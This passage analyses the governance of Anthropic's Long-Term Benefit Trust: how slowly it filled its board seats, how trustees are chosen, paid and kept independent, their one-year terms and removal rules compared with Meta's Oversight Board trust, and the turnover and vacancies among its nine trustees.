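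The effect is limited. Daniela Amodei is one member of the committee, which can send a dispute over one of the Trust's seats to the employees but can't settle it, and has no such power over the other three. Anthropic may also satisfy some of the rules it is exempt from. Four of the six directors in October were not executives, and Reed Hastings, one of the Trust's choices, is the lead independent director. Still, Anthropic could have chosen to keep executives off this committee, which would have made the committee's check on the Trust easier to defend.

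The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official who has also been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. The Trust elected both, so its directors have a natural place to examine a dangerous model before the full board votes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic a low score in 2025 for oversight by a board risk committee, and the committee described in the prospectus at least begins to address that weakness.

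Neither member made his career in AI research, though Narasimhan has long experience of getting risky products through a strict approval process, which may be relevant to a release decision. Two people with other demanding careers can't check much technical work themselves, so they will need staff or outside experts who don't depend on the managers under review. The committee also has only the powers that the board or the company's rules give it. If it can only make recommendations, stopping a release would still take four votes on the full board.

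### The other three seats

Before the offering, common and preferred stockholders filled these seats separately. Now voting stockholders fill all three in a single general vote, and the founders' Class F share carries more votes than all the other shares combined. Early investors have lost the seat they used to fill. By Zinner's figures, Amazon and Google together owned about 28% of Anthropic after the offering, but they hold Class N stock and have no vote in these elections.

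The founders have to agree among themselves to use this power. According to 凤凰网, if they can't form a majority, their share is voted in proportion to the votes of ordinary stockholders, so it has no effect on the outcome. A split among the founders would therefore let public stockholders choose the three directors, without giving the Trust any more seats.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they keep the Class F share, and that the Trust will run it once enough of them have left. He is right about the founders' everyday control, since they manage the company and can keep allies in three of its board seats. But four Trust-elected directors, if united, could replace the chief executive today, even though the founders still hold all their votes. His prediction that the Trust will eventually run Anthropic seems too strong, because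 the trustees would still have to work through directors, who would have to work through whoever was managing the company.

Anthropic's directors do not currently serve staggered terms. When the founders' Class F stock ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. KSL compares this to the US Senate. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, since a buyer who wins one election gets only about a third of the seats, but most large American companies have abandoned them this century.

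As long as the Trust keeps its four seats, staggered terms add little protection against a takeover, because outside investors could win the other three seats and still be in the minority. The terms would matter much more if the Class T stock disappeared, because a buyer would then need at least two annual elections to win a majority. Anthropic has planned for that possibility and for the stock passing to someone who doesn't share its mission. In either case, its directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose.

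Staggered terms could also weaken the Trust. Delaware law protects directors with staggered terms from removal without cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the new terms applied to Class T directors and the charter made no exception for them, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director they were unhappy with.

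## How quickly the Trust filled its board seats

The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors in November 2024, but the directors it had elected did not make up a majority of the board until 14 April 2026, 17 months later. One of them resigned after 38 days, which left the board evenly split between directors the Trust had elected and other directors.

The delay matters because an unused right to fill a seat gives the trustees no say on the board, and anyone who holds the seat in the meantime has no obligation to them.

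### When each seat became available

The 2023 charter gave the Trust its board seats in stages. Morley and colleagues describe a five-member board, with the Trust electing one member at first, then two, and eventually three. Each increase would come after a set time or once Anthropic had raised enough money. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, also mentions milestones based on time and funding.

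In the last step, the Trust would gain its third seat on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader's comment on AI Lab Watch's analysis quotes this rule from the charter, which AI Lab Watch obtained from the state of Delaware in 2024.

The funding condition for the last step was met long before the date-based one. The step took effect in November 2024, so the board must have determined that the condition was met around March of that year, when Amazon completed a $4 billion investment. The second seat was due in July 2024, so from that spring the trustees could expect two more seats before the end of the year.

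The Trust's first right to elect a director probably began between May and December 2023, because Anthropic created the Class T stock that May and had always planned to hold the first election that year.

Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven seats and gave the Trust four of them. Zinner dates the Trust's right to the fourth seat to February 2026. That is consistent with the appointments, since the board had five members at the start of that month and seven by mid-April. The Trust kept its one-seat majority, though its share of the seats fell from 60% to 57%.

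### Who joined and who left

Early in 2024 the board had four members, none of whom the Trust had chosen. They were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder.

On 29 May 2024 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent, to the board. It also announced that Muehlhauser was stepping down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. These changes gave the Trust its first director but left the board at four people.

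The Trust's second appointment came almost exactly a year later, on 28 May 2025, when it chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

Chris Liddell joined on 13 February 2026, the day Bloomberg published *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Anthropic had credited the Trust with appointing Kreps and Hastings, but when it announced Liddell's appointment it did not say who had chosen him, only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board. loops concluded that the Trust must have chosen him, because stockholders had filled all three of their seats with other people.

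The Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026. This raised the Trust's share of directors from three out of six to four out of seven, a majority, as Anthropic announced that day.

Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026 after two years as a director. He announced it on LinkedIn, and loops, who linked to the post, presumed that he had a conflict of interest, which suggests Kreps did not give this as his reason.

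His seat was still empty on 7 October. The newest items on Anthropic's *Announcements* page, which run to 10 November, include no new director.

| Date | Change | Seats the Trust could fill | Trust-elected directors | All directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First right begins | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 29 May 2024 | Kreps joins and Muehlhauser leaves | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| July 2024 | Second right begins | 2 | 1 | 4 |
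| November 2024 | Third right begins | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 28 May 2025 | Hastings joins | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Liddell joins; the fourth right begins the same month | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 October 2026 | Kreps's seat still empty | 4 | 3 | 6 |

### How much of the right went unused

A simple way to measure the delay is to count unused seat-months, one for each month that the trustees could have filled a seat but had no director of their own in it. The calculation below runs from July 2024 to October 2026. It starts in July 2024 because the first right has no firm start date.

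| Period | Seats the Trust could fill | Trust-elected directors | Months | Unused seat-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2024 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| May 2025 to February 2026 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| February to April 2026 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| April to May 2026 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| May to October 2026 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | | 27 | 32 |

Over those 27 months, the trustees had the right to fill seats for a total of 85 seat-months and left 32 of them, or about 38%, unused. The count uses whole months, so it could be off by one or two. Including the wait for Kreps would add between five and twelve unused seat-months, depending on when in 2023 the trustees first had the right to fill a seat. If Kreps's seat stayed empty after October, each additional month would add one more.

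The Trust's seats went unfilled mostly early on. Between November 2024 and May 2025, the Trust was entitled to three directors and had one. It did much better in the six months after Liddell's arrival, although it had all its seats filled for only five and a half weeks.

Anthropic could reasonably answer that it promised less than this calculation assumes. In 2023 it committed that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and the Trust reached a majority about 13 months before the charter's final date of 24 May 2027. The Trust was late only because Anthropic raised money so fast that the right to elect a majority took effect two and a half years before that date. But the schedule included a funding trigger because a company with billions of dollars to spend on AI can do more good and more harm than a small one, so it needs directors chosen by the trustees sooner.

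### Did the trustees neglect the right?

The second seat is the best evidence of neglect. The trustees took ten months to fill it after gaining the right to do so in July 2024, even though Muehlhauser's departure had left a vacancy and they didn't have to remove anyone.

AI Lab Watch complained in 2024 that the Trust had not elected a successor to Muehlhauser or replaced two of its own trustees who had left. The trustee vacancies may partly explain the delay in filling the board seat, since three trustees with other jobs were doing work meant for five. Even so, the delay would still be a kind of neglect, because the trustees could have appointed more trustees.

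Only Anthropic and its large stockholders could take the trustees to court, and they lost nothing when a seat stayed empty, so they had little reason to hurry the trustees. Several outsiders wrote blog posts arguing that the board needed another independent director, but they could not sue.

The vacancy in the two months before July 2024 has a more innocent explanation. The Trust did not yet have the right to fill Muehlhauser's seat, and whoever did would have been choosing a director for only a few weeks.

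### Did someone constrain them?

More worryingly, Anthropic or its investors may have found ways to keep the Trust's majority from mattering. A clause in earlier versions of the charter lends this some support. According to loops, matters listed in a confidential agreement with investors needed the approval of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or 61% of all directors. The clause was not in the September 2023 charter but was there by March 2025, so it was added around the time the Trust gained its majority.

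Whoever set the threshold at 61% probably knew that a full set of Trust-elected directors would fall one point short, since three directors out of five are 60% of the board. Suppose the list included taking on a very large debt, and the Trust's three directors wanted to do it while the other two did not. The Trust's directors would win an ordinary vote 3–2, but under this clause they would lose unless they persuaded Razavi, whose vote alone was enough, or one of the Amodeis.

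Still, investors in private companies commonly ask for a say over a list of major decisions, and we cannot tell without the list whether it covered safety or the chief executive's job. The clause also does not explain the empty seats, because it did not stop the trustees from electing directors. It restricted what those directors could do once elected. If anything, investors who bargained for such a clause seem to have expected the trustees to fill their seats. By October 2026 the clause was no longer in the charter.

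The Trust's voting agreement could also have slowed a search, but there is no public evidence that it did. Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but this is weak evidence that it was hiding something, because within nine weeks the company was advertising the Trust's majority.

### Waiting for a larger board

The third seat was already occupied, which explains the Trust's delay in filling it better than neglect does. Once Hastings joined in May 2025, the board had five members: two appointed by the Trust, the two Amodeis and Razavi. The Trust was entitled to three of the five seats, so one of the other three directors must have held a seat that now belonged to the Trust. This was most likely Daniela Amodei, in a seat that common stockholders had previously filled.

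To use their third right, the trustees would therefore have had to replace Anthropic's president and co-founder. They had the authority to do this, but it would have been a very hostile way to begin, and they may also have thought she was a good director. A larger board allowed everyone to stay and the Trust to still have its majority. Liddell joined in the same month that the Trust's fourth right began, and Narasimhan followed two months later, as one would expect if the trustees had been waiting for the extra seats.

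Daniela Amodei's seat accounts for 15 of the 32 unused seat-months, from November 2024 to February 2026. If the trustees deliberately left her in it, they arguably used their right by choosing her. The unused total would then fall to 17 seat-months, or 20% of those they were entitled to fill.

That way of counting is generous. The third seat was meant to give people outside the company a majority, but one of the company's top executives seems to have held it for 15 months. The trustees also couldn't add seats themselves, because that required a change to the charter, so if they were waiting for a larger board, they depended on the company to create it.

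### Careful searches and the stock market listing

The trustees may have been choosy. A suitable director needs experience of large organizations, time to spare and no serious conflict with Anthropic's business, which now extends across much of the economy. People like Hastings and Narasimhan have many other offers. A bad choice could do more damage than a late one, because the trustees have little control over directors after electing them.

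The argument is sensible, but the only public evidence for it is the quality of the people chosen. Neither Anthropic nor the trustees seem to have explained the timing of any appointment. In the announcements, Daniela Amodei praised Liddell's judgment and Narasimhan's record of bringing new medicines to patients, which helps explain why the Trust would want them but not why it wanted them in 2026. The trustees could have started looking in March 2024, and they took about 14 months from then to fill the second seat, compared with the eight months built into the charter's funding trigger.

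The trustees filled seats fastest in 2026, when Anthropic had its own reasons to want a full board. Two directors joined in 60 days, and the company confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June. A company preparing to list its stock needs experienced directors to sit on its committees and reassure investors. Bloomberg noted that Liddell had played a key role in taking General Motors public.

The timing fits a Trust that moves at the company's pace better than one that fills its seats as soon as it can. Mowshowitz drew a related conclusion from the prospectus, writing that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". But the timing doesn't mean that management picked the new directors. Sensible trustees would also want a strong board before a listing, and they may have begun both searches long before.

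### The vacancy since May 2026

Kreps's seat differs because the trustees had filled it and then lost their director. If he did leave over a conflict of interest, he was right to resign, and the trustees may have had little warning. Five months is a normal time to look for a director of a company this large. But conflicts of interest can't explain the delays of 2024 and 2025, since no public evidence connects them with those seats.

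loops thought that the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat", and the calendar supports the complaint. The vacancy cost the Trust its majority during the very months in which Anthropic prepared its listing and the new charter that created the founders' share. The trustees could have appointed even a temporary director while they looked for a permanent one, provided they could find someone both willing and qualified to serve for a few months.

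## How trustees are chosen and kept apart from the company

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have chosen their successors since then. Trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock. The company hears about candidates in advance but probably cannot reject them. These protections are fairly strong, but they did not stop Anthropic from hiring a trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as a senior executive in August 2026.

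### The first five

Anthropic said in 2023 that its board had picked the trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. The board wanted thoughtful people of strong character who understood how AI might develop and affect society. It chose Neil Buddy Shah as chair, along with Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US.

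The Trust had no members at the start, so someone else had to choose them. It had also not yet elected any of the directors, so the people it was meant to hold to account picked all of its first members. The separate formation committee that Schuett and colleagues lean toward would have put some distance between the Trust and those people.

Some of the first trustees also moved in the same circles as the people who chose them. Shah had been managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as 凤凰网 notes, and Robinson went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both organizations have close links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited resources and have long worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, the employer of former Anthropic director Luke Muehlhauser, has close links to the movement too. It is awkward to oppose people who share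 your friends and assumptions, and a ban on owning stock doesn't change that. Still, these links didn't necessarily make the trustees lenient toward Anthropic, since the movement includes some of the company's harsher critics.

The board's original choice of trustees matters less as those trustees leave, but Shah has been in office for every later appointment and so could vote on each one.

### What consultation allows

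In 2023 Anthropic said only that the trustees would elect future trustees. When it announced Richard Fontaine's appointment in 2025, it added that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic", and it used similar wording for Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke in 2026. The company may have changed the rule or described it more fully.

Consultation could mean anything from a courtesy notice to a veto, but the final prospectus is more specific. According to Zinner, the trustees appoint new members by majority vote and give advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board.

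Advance notice is useful because the company may know of a conflict of interest that the trustees do not, such as a candidate's consulting contract with one of Anthropic's competitors. It also gives management a chance to object. The committee might tell the trustees that a candidate who had criticized Anthropic's safety record would be hard to work with. The trustees could still appoint her, but they would be doing so against the company's advice. Because Daniela Amodei sits on this committee, one of the executives the trustees are supposed to check can learn about each candidate before the appointment.

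The company very probably cannot veto the choice of a trustee, and a right to notice is much weaker than a veto. The committee can challenge the trustees' choice for the designated board seat, but 凤凰网 describes no such step for trustees and reports that the current trustees will fill the Trust's empty seat themselves.

The company can presumably still suggest candidates, as anyone can. This may give it more influence than a formal objection would, because four busy trustees looking for a fifth will welcome a good suggestion. Anthropic has not said who proposed any of the four trustees appointed since 2023. Fontaine mentioned conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei in the announcement of his appointment, but these don't show that they proposed him, since any careful candidate would want to meet the company's leaders before accepting. Formally, the trustees appointed Christopher Stubbs.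 Kahn wrote that Anthropic had named him to the Trust, but that may be only a journalist's shorthand.

In early October, loops noted that the Trust Agreement might contain unpublished rules about selecting trustees. The voting agreement that may have bound the Trust when it elected directors doesn't appear by name in Rijo's list of the prospectus exhibits. The list does include a stockholders' agreement, which can contain similar promises, so it doesn't rule out a restriction on how the Trust votes for directors. Neither kind of contract would normally decide who becomes a trustee.

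Outsiders could not check the selection rules while the trustees were using them. Bilanz still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed on 22 October 2026. Anthropic published the Trust Agreement four days later, after all nine trustees to date had taken office.

### Stock, pay and donations

When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it said that trustees hold no equity in the company, do not share in its profits and are paid "only for their time and service". This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A trustee would lose no money if Anthropic's shares fell by a fifth because the company delayed a model, whereas someone with $5 million of stock would lose $1 million.

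Anthropic did not say how much trustees are paid or who pays them. The Trust's share brings in no income, so the company probably pays them. A fee that doesn't depend on the share price gives trustees no reason to favor profits, but trustees who rely on it have a reason to avoid losing the position. This would probably matter little to a former chair of the Federal Reserve but could matter more to someone who had given up other work to serve. Schuett and colleagues would prefer that the company commit money in advance through a separate fund, which would help here too.

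Now that Anthropic's stock trades publicly, a ban on every indirect holding would be impractical, because anyone with retirement savings in a broad American stock fund may own a little of the company. If a trustee had $1 million in a fund that was 2% Anthropic, they would indirectly hold $20,000 of its stock. A 20% fall in the stock would cost them $4,000, which is too little for a sensible person to compromise their judgment over.

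Other indirect interests are harder to dismiss. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, so a trustee with a large holding of either company's stock would have a financial interest in Anthropic's success. So would a trustee whose spouse owned Anthropic stock. Anthropic's announcements cover only the trustees' own holdings, whereas Nasdaq's definition of an independent director takes account of many ties through family members.

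Donations may be the biggest problem. Most of the trustees have worked for charities, universities or think tanks, which depend on gifts and grants, and Anthropic is about to become a very large donor. In October the company said it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which Kahn reports will give money to philanthropic organizations. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported that month, those shares would be worth about $75 billion.

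If the fund gave $50 million a year to a health charity run by a trustee, that trustee would still own no stock and might earn no more. But the charity's staff and patients would depend on Anthropic's goodwill and, because the fund's wealth is in Anthropic stock, on the share price. A conscientious trustee might find that harder to put aside than a personal gain. The example is plausible, since Shah runs a global health organization and Fontaine runs a think tank. A simple rule against grants to trustees' employers would deal with the problem, as long as it also covered employers they had recently left or were about to join.

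Anthropic's money can reach charities in other ways. Rijo found that two charitable stockholders had given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him vote their shares. The exhibits also cover donation matching, in which a company adds to its employees' gifts. An employee of a charity that owns Anthropic stock could truthfully say they own none, even though the charity's budget rises and falls with the share price.

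Trustees can also become too involved in the company's work. Anthropic said that Bernanke would offer insight on its economic research and other areas. Giving advice is part of a trustee's job, and his will probably improve Anthropic's research. But if he helped design a study of how AI affects employment, he would be poorly placed to judge whether the company had taken the results seriously.

### From trustee to executive

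When Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment to the Trust on 21 January, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He planned to leave in July and return to Stanford University, where he would lead a research center and a scholarship program. He praised Anthropic's leaders for their "genuine commitment to thinking deeply" about the effects of their work on society.

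He went to Anthropic instead. The company named him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August, according to Dastin's Reuters report, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. He would manage its relations with the US government and report to Daniela Amodei, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Anthropic had good reasons to want Cuéllar, since he had served in three presidential administrations and the company was then in disputes with the government over a Pentagon blacklist and over exports.

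PYMNTS's *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief* reported that Cuéllar stepped down from the Trust to take the job, and quoted praise from the company's announcement for his "sound judgment and civic-mindedness." His own statement, in San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026), was about the choices governments face over AI. Neither remark shows who first raised the idea of a job, or when.

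Kahn dates Cuéllar's departure from the Trust to August, so at most a few days passed between his last day as a trustee and the announcement on the 4th. He must have discussed the job while still a trustee. Anthropic's announcements about its trustees don't mention a waiting period, and if the Trust had one, it did not prevent this.

American law is stricter about some comparable moves. An accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit while at the firm within the previous year. Federal officials negotiating for a job with a company must normally stay out of government decisions that would affect it.

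There is no evidence that Cuéllar did anything improper. His plans for Stanford suggest that he didn't join the Trust in the hope of working for Anthropic, and he gave up his seat when he took the job. But a company seldom hires someone this senior in a few days. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July, less than four weeks before Cuéllar became an executive, it listed Cuéllar as one of the three other trustees, so he probably had one of three votes on the appointment. If he was already discussing the job when the trustees chose Bernanke, a future executive probably helped choose one of the people who oversee management. Anthropic could settle whether this happened by publishing the date the discussions began and any decisions from which he withdrew.

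The effect on other trustees matters more than anything Cuéllar himself did. They now know that a trustee can become a senior executive within days. Trustees may not own stock while in office, but that ban doesn't remove the incentive of a future job, which would usually come with stock. A trustee who saw a one in ten chance of a job with $10 million in stock would have an expected gain of $1 million that depended on the goodwill of the executives they were supposed to check.

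A trustee in this position could favor management without acting corruptly. Choosing between two good candidates for a board seat, they might prefer the one management would find easier to deal with and sincerely believe they had chosen on merit.

A job at Anthropic would tempt some trustees much more than others. Bernanke probably doesn't want a policy job there, and only one of the nine people who have served as trustees has moved to the company. Letting trustees move also has benefits. A former trustee may raise the Trust's concerns in executive meetings that no trustee attends. A long ban could also deter experts, who would have to rule out one of the largest employers in their field to take a part-time position. Still, a one-year wait would probably deter few good candidates, and requiring trustees to disclose job talks and withdraw from the Trust's decisions during them would deter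 even fewer.

### Who else could choose the trustees

The best argument for letting trustees choose one another is that investors get no vote on who becomes a trustee, however much of Anthropic they buy. The trustees also know better than most outsiders what skills their group lacks.

A group that picks its own members risks permanently changing character. For example, a Trust might have three trustees who are willing to confront management and two who prefer to avoid conflict. If one of the three retires, the remaining four are evenly split, and neither side can elect the person it wants. They might compromise on someone pleasant whom the company speaks highly of, but who turns out to dislike confrontation. The cautious trustees would then have three of the five votes and could choose every later trustee without breaking any rules.

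Nobody outside the Trust is well placed to correct this. Stockholders might overrule the trustees, as AI Lab Watch warned in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, and the largest stockholders could sue them under the terms that Morley and colleagues described. But stockholders have little reason to act against trustees who are too friendly to the company.

Having the company appoint trustees would be worse. This was tolerable for choosing the first trustees, but as a permanent rule it would let management replace any trustee who challenged it with a more compliant one.

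If a government appointed the trustees, voters would have at least an indirect say. But governments regulate AI companies and buy from them, and a president in a dispute with Anthropic could use the appointments to win it. Governments can also neglect to make appointments. The US president once had the right to appoint five of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, but stopped using it in 2004, four years before the government had to rescue the company.

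Outside bodies such as a national academy of sciences or a group of universities would be harder for management or a president to control. But they would have less reason to choose trustees carefully, and some might be hoping for a grant from Anthropic's new fund.

The most promising arrangement is probably to have outside bodies choose some of the trustees. If they chose two of the five, the other three could still elect directors on their own, which would limit the damage from a careless or hostile appointment. But the sitting trustees could no longer fill every seat with people like themselves. The outside appointees would owe the other trustees nothing. They would see how the others dealt with management, vote against them when necessary, and be able to resign publicly if the others stopped doing their job.

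## How secure trustees are in office, and how long they have stayed

Trustees serve one-year terms, and their fellow trustees decide who stays. The company therefore has no obvious way to dismiss a trustee it dislikes, but every trustee needs the others' approval each year. Nine people have held the Trust's five seats since September 2023. Five of them have left, three after seven months or less, and at least one seat has been empty since December 2023.

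### One-year terms

When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it gave trustees one-year terms and left later elections to the trustees. Morley and colleagues explain that short terms make the trustees re-evaluate one another, and say that the trustees consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The trustees have probably done so from the start, although Anthropic's announcement didn't mention it.

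Annual elections make it easy to drop a trustee who has stopped reading the papers or attending meetings. The other trustees don't have to prove misconduct, which would be unpleasant and might end in court. Short terms may also help with recruitment, since a person who runs a large organization can more easily commit to one year than five.

The same feature makes it easy to drop a trustee for disagreeing. Suppose that one of five trustees has been pressing the others to replace a director, and that two of her colleagues support her while two want her to leave. A 2–2 vote wouldn't be enough to remove her during her term. But if she needs a majority to be re-elected when her term ends, the same vote would end her time in office, without anyone having to accuse her of anything or give a reason. This assumes that she can't vote on her own re-election and that the Trust Agreement, unlike many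 such documents, doesn't keep her in place until a successor arrives.

The risk of losing office also grows with each election. If a trustee who often disagrees has a 10% chance of losing each one, then with one-year terms the chance of winning the five re-elections needed to serve six years is about 59%. With three-year terms, the trustee would need only one re-election and have a 90% chance of serving six years. The 10% is invented, but any constant risk gives the same pattern. This is one reason the three-year terms that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose look sensible and one-year terms look short.

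Anthropic has no vote in trustee elections. But if the trustees consult the company about re-elections as well as new candidates, management can object to a sitting trustee every year, and a trustee who expects that may be more selective about when to oppose management.

Short terms can also protect trustees who do little. The first five trustees started together, so unless the Trust Agreement staggered their terms, all five needed re-election at about the same time. Trustees who depend on each other's votes have a good reason to re-elect everyone. The problem should have eased since, because the newer trustees joined in different months.

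### Removal before a term ends

A one-year term doesn't necessarily guarantee a year in office. In 2023 Anthropic did not explain whether anyone could remove a trustee during a term, on what grounds or by what vote. The binding rules are in the Trust Agreement, which Rijo lists as Exhibit 99.1 to the prospectus. The company's summaries don't include the answer, so the score for removal has to be "unknown" until someone checks the agreement.

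The power to remove a trustee without cause would matter more if some people held it than if others did. It would make only a modest difference if fellow trustees held it, because they can already decline to re-elect any colleague within 12 months, and a trustee has on average about six months left in a term.

If Anthropic's board could remove trustees, that would be far more serious. Directors could then dismiss the people who elect them, and the chief executive could lobby for a dismissal. The board is unlikely to have this right, because it would contradict the designers' explanation that trustees evaluate one another and the company's description of the Trust as an independent body. A right to remove a trustee only for a crime or a serious breach of duty would be easier to defend, as long as someone outside the company decided whether the breach had happened.

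Stockholders have at least two indirect ways to remove a trustee. Those who can enforce the Trust in court could presumably ask a judge to do it, and Delaware courts can remove trustees for reasons such as a breach of trust or unfitness. A judge is unlikely to see an unpopular choice of director as either. The other way is to change the Trust itself.

Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the article on Ben & Jerry's, would probably see a danger in making trustees too secure in office. He complained to Fortune (2026) that nobody could easily remove Ben & Jerry's independent directors. According to Fortune, seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in the dispute.

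Annual elections answer only part of this objection. The other four trustees can replace a reckless colleague at the next election, a few months later, but if all five agree on a reckless plan, they can re-elect each other indefinitely. The directors of Ben & Jerry's acted together in this way, and one-year terms would not have stopped them.

### How Meta's trust handles removal

Meta's Oversight Board also depends on a Delaware purpose trust. The board's members decide what stays on Facebook. The trustees, whom Meta appoints, manage the money and administration, and part of their job is to protect the members' independent judgment.

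The trust agreement of the Oversight Board (2019), as amended on 22 December 2025, gives a trustee a first term of two years and later terms of three, with no limit on the number of terms. The other trustees can remove a colleague at any time, with or without cause, by a majority of all trustees then serving, which takes four of the other five on a full body of six and both of the others on a body of three.

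Meta can remove a trustee during a term if someone has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing the trustee of gross negligence, willful misconduct or certain other serious wrongs, or if the trustee has been indicted for or convicted of such a crime. The complaint requirement is a low bar because anyone can make an accusation.

Meta has a much broader power around the end of each term. It can direct a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of a term or early in the next one. The published copy gives the length of this second period as "sixtwelve (612) months", evidently an uncorrected edit from six to twelve.

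If a Meta trustee whose first term began on 1 January 2026 angered the company in March 2027 by refusing to cut the Oversight Board's budget, Meta could not remove her until July unless someone accused her of serious wrongdoing. Meta could then remove her at any time until the end of 2028, if the later period is twelve months. If she stayed in office, she would be safe from such removal for the next 18 months, until July 2030. Meta can therefore remove a long-serving trustee without an accusation of serious wrongdoing about half of the time.

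An Anthropic trustee who did something similar would face an election within a year, but fellow trustees would be voting. On the public evidence, Anthropic's trustees are more secure against the company than Meta's and probably less secure against each other. Security against the company matters more for independence, because fellow trustees have much less reason than management to punish someone for checking management. This would change if most trustees came to see their role as supporting the company.

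Meta's agreement does handle empty seats better. It requires at least three trustees, and a resignation that would take the number below three takes effect only when a successor accepts. If a departure leaves fewer than three and Meta hasn't filled the seat within 90 days, a remaining trustee can ask a court to fill it. Anthropic has announced no minimum number of trustees and no deadline for filling empty seats.

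### The nine trustees

The table counts service in whole months up to October 2026, starting from the public announcement of the first trustees in September 2023.

| Trustee | Joined | Left | Months served | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | September 2023 | In office | 37 | |
| Jason Matheny | September 2023 | December 2023 | 3 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
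| Paul Christiano | September 2023 | April 2024 | 7 | A job at the U.S. AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 | Unclear |
| Zach Robinson | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 | Unclear |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | In office | 16 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 21 January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 | A job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | 9 July 2026 | In office | 3 | |
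| Christopher Stubbs | 21 October 2026 | In office | 0 | |

The January date for Bahl and Robinson is when Anthropic published their farewells, in its announcement welcoming Cuéllar. They may have stopped serving somewhat earlier.

The median length of service is seven months, both for the five trustees who have left and for all nine who have served. The median for all nine will rise because four are still serving, including two who have just joined. But three of the five who left did so before finishing their first one-year term.

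Trustees who stayed long enough to need re-election seem to have won it. If terms run from the announcement of each appointment, Shah has been re-elected three times, Bahl and Robinson twice each, and Fontaine once. That makes eight re-elections, with no known refusals. On the same assumption, every departure fell in the middle of a term, so none looks like a failure to win re-election. But the formal terms could have started on other dates, and a trustee who expected to lose might have left without a vote.

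Anthropic was slow to publicize the first departures on its website. A page quoted in the discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* explained why Matheny and Christiano had left and promised that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". It listed Jay Kreps as a director, so Anthropic must have written that version in late May 2024 or later, more than five months after Matheny left. The person who quoted it already knew who remained, so the news had come out some other way. But an outsider relying on the original announcement would have thought the Trust had five members when it had three.

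Later departures became public sooner, usually as part of other news. Bahl's and Robinson's were reported in the announcement of a new trustee, and Cuéllar's in coverage of his new job. With almost no effort, the company could make all of this easy to check by publishing the dates on which each trustee joined, left or won re-election.

### Three years with empty seats

Multiplying the number of empty seats by the months they stayed empty gives vacant trustee-months.

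| Period | Trustees | Months | Vacant trustee-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| January to July 2026 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| July to August 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| August to October 2026 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 37 | 56 |

The Trust had all five trustees for only three of the 37 months. By late October 2026, it had been short of five trustees for 34 months in a row, and one seat was still empty. Five full seats would have given 185 trustee-months, and about 30% of those were vacant.

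The Trust came close to filling its open seats in July 2026, when Bernanke's arrival brought the number of trustees to four and Anthropic said that another would follow, according to 杨 in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*. Cuéllar then left within a month, and Stubbs filled one of the two open seats in October, as Kahn reported.

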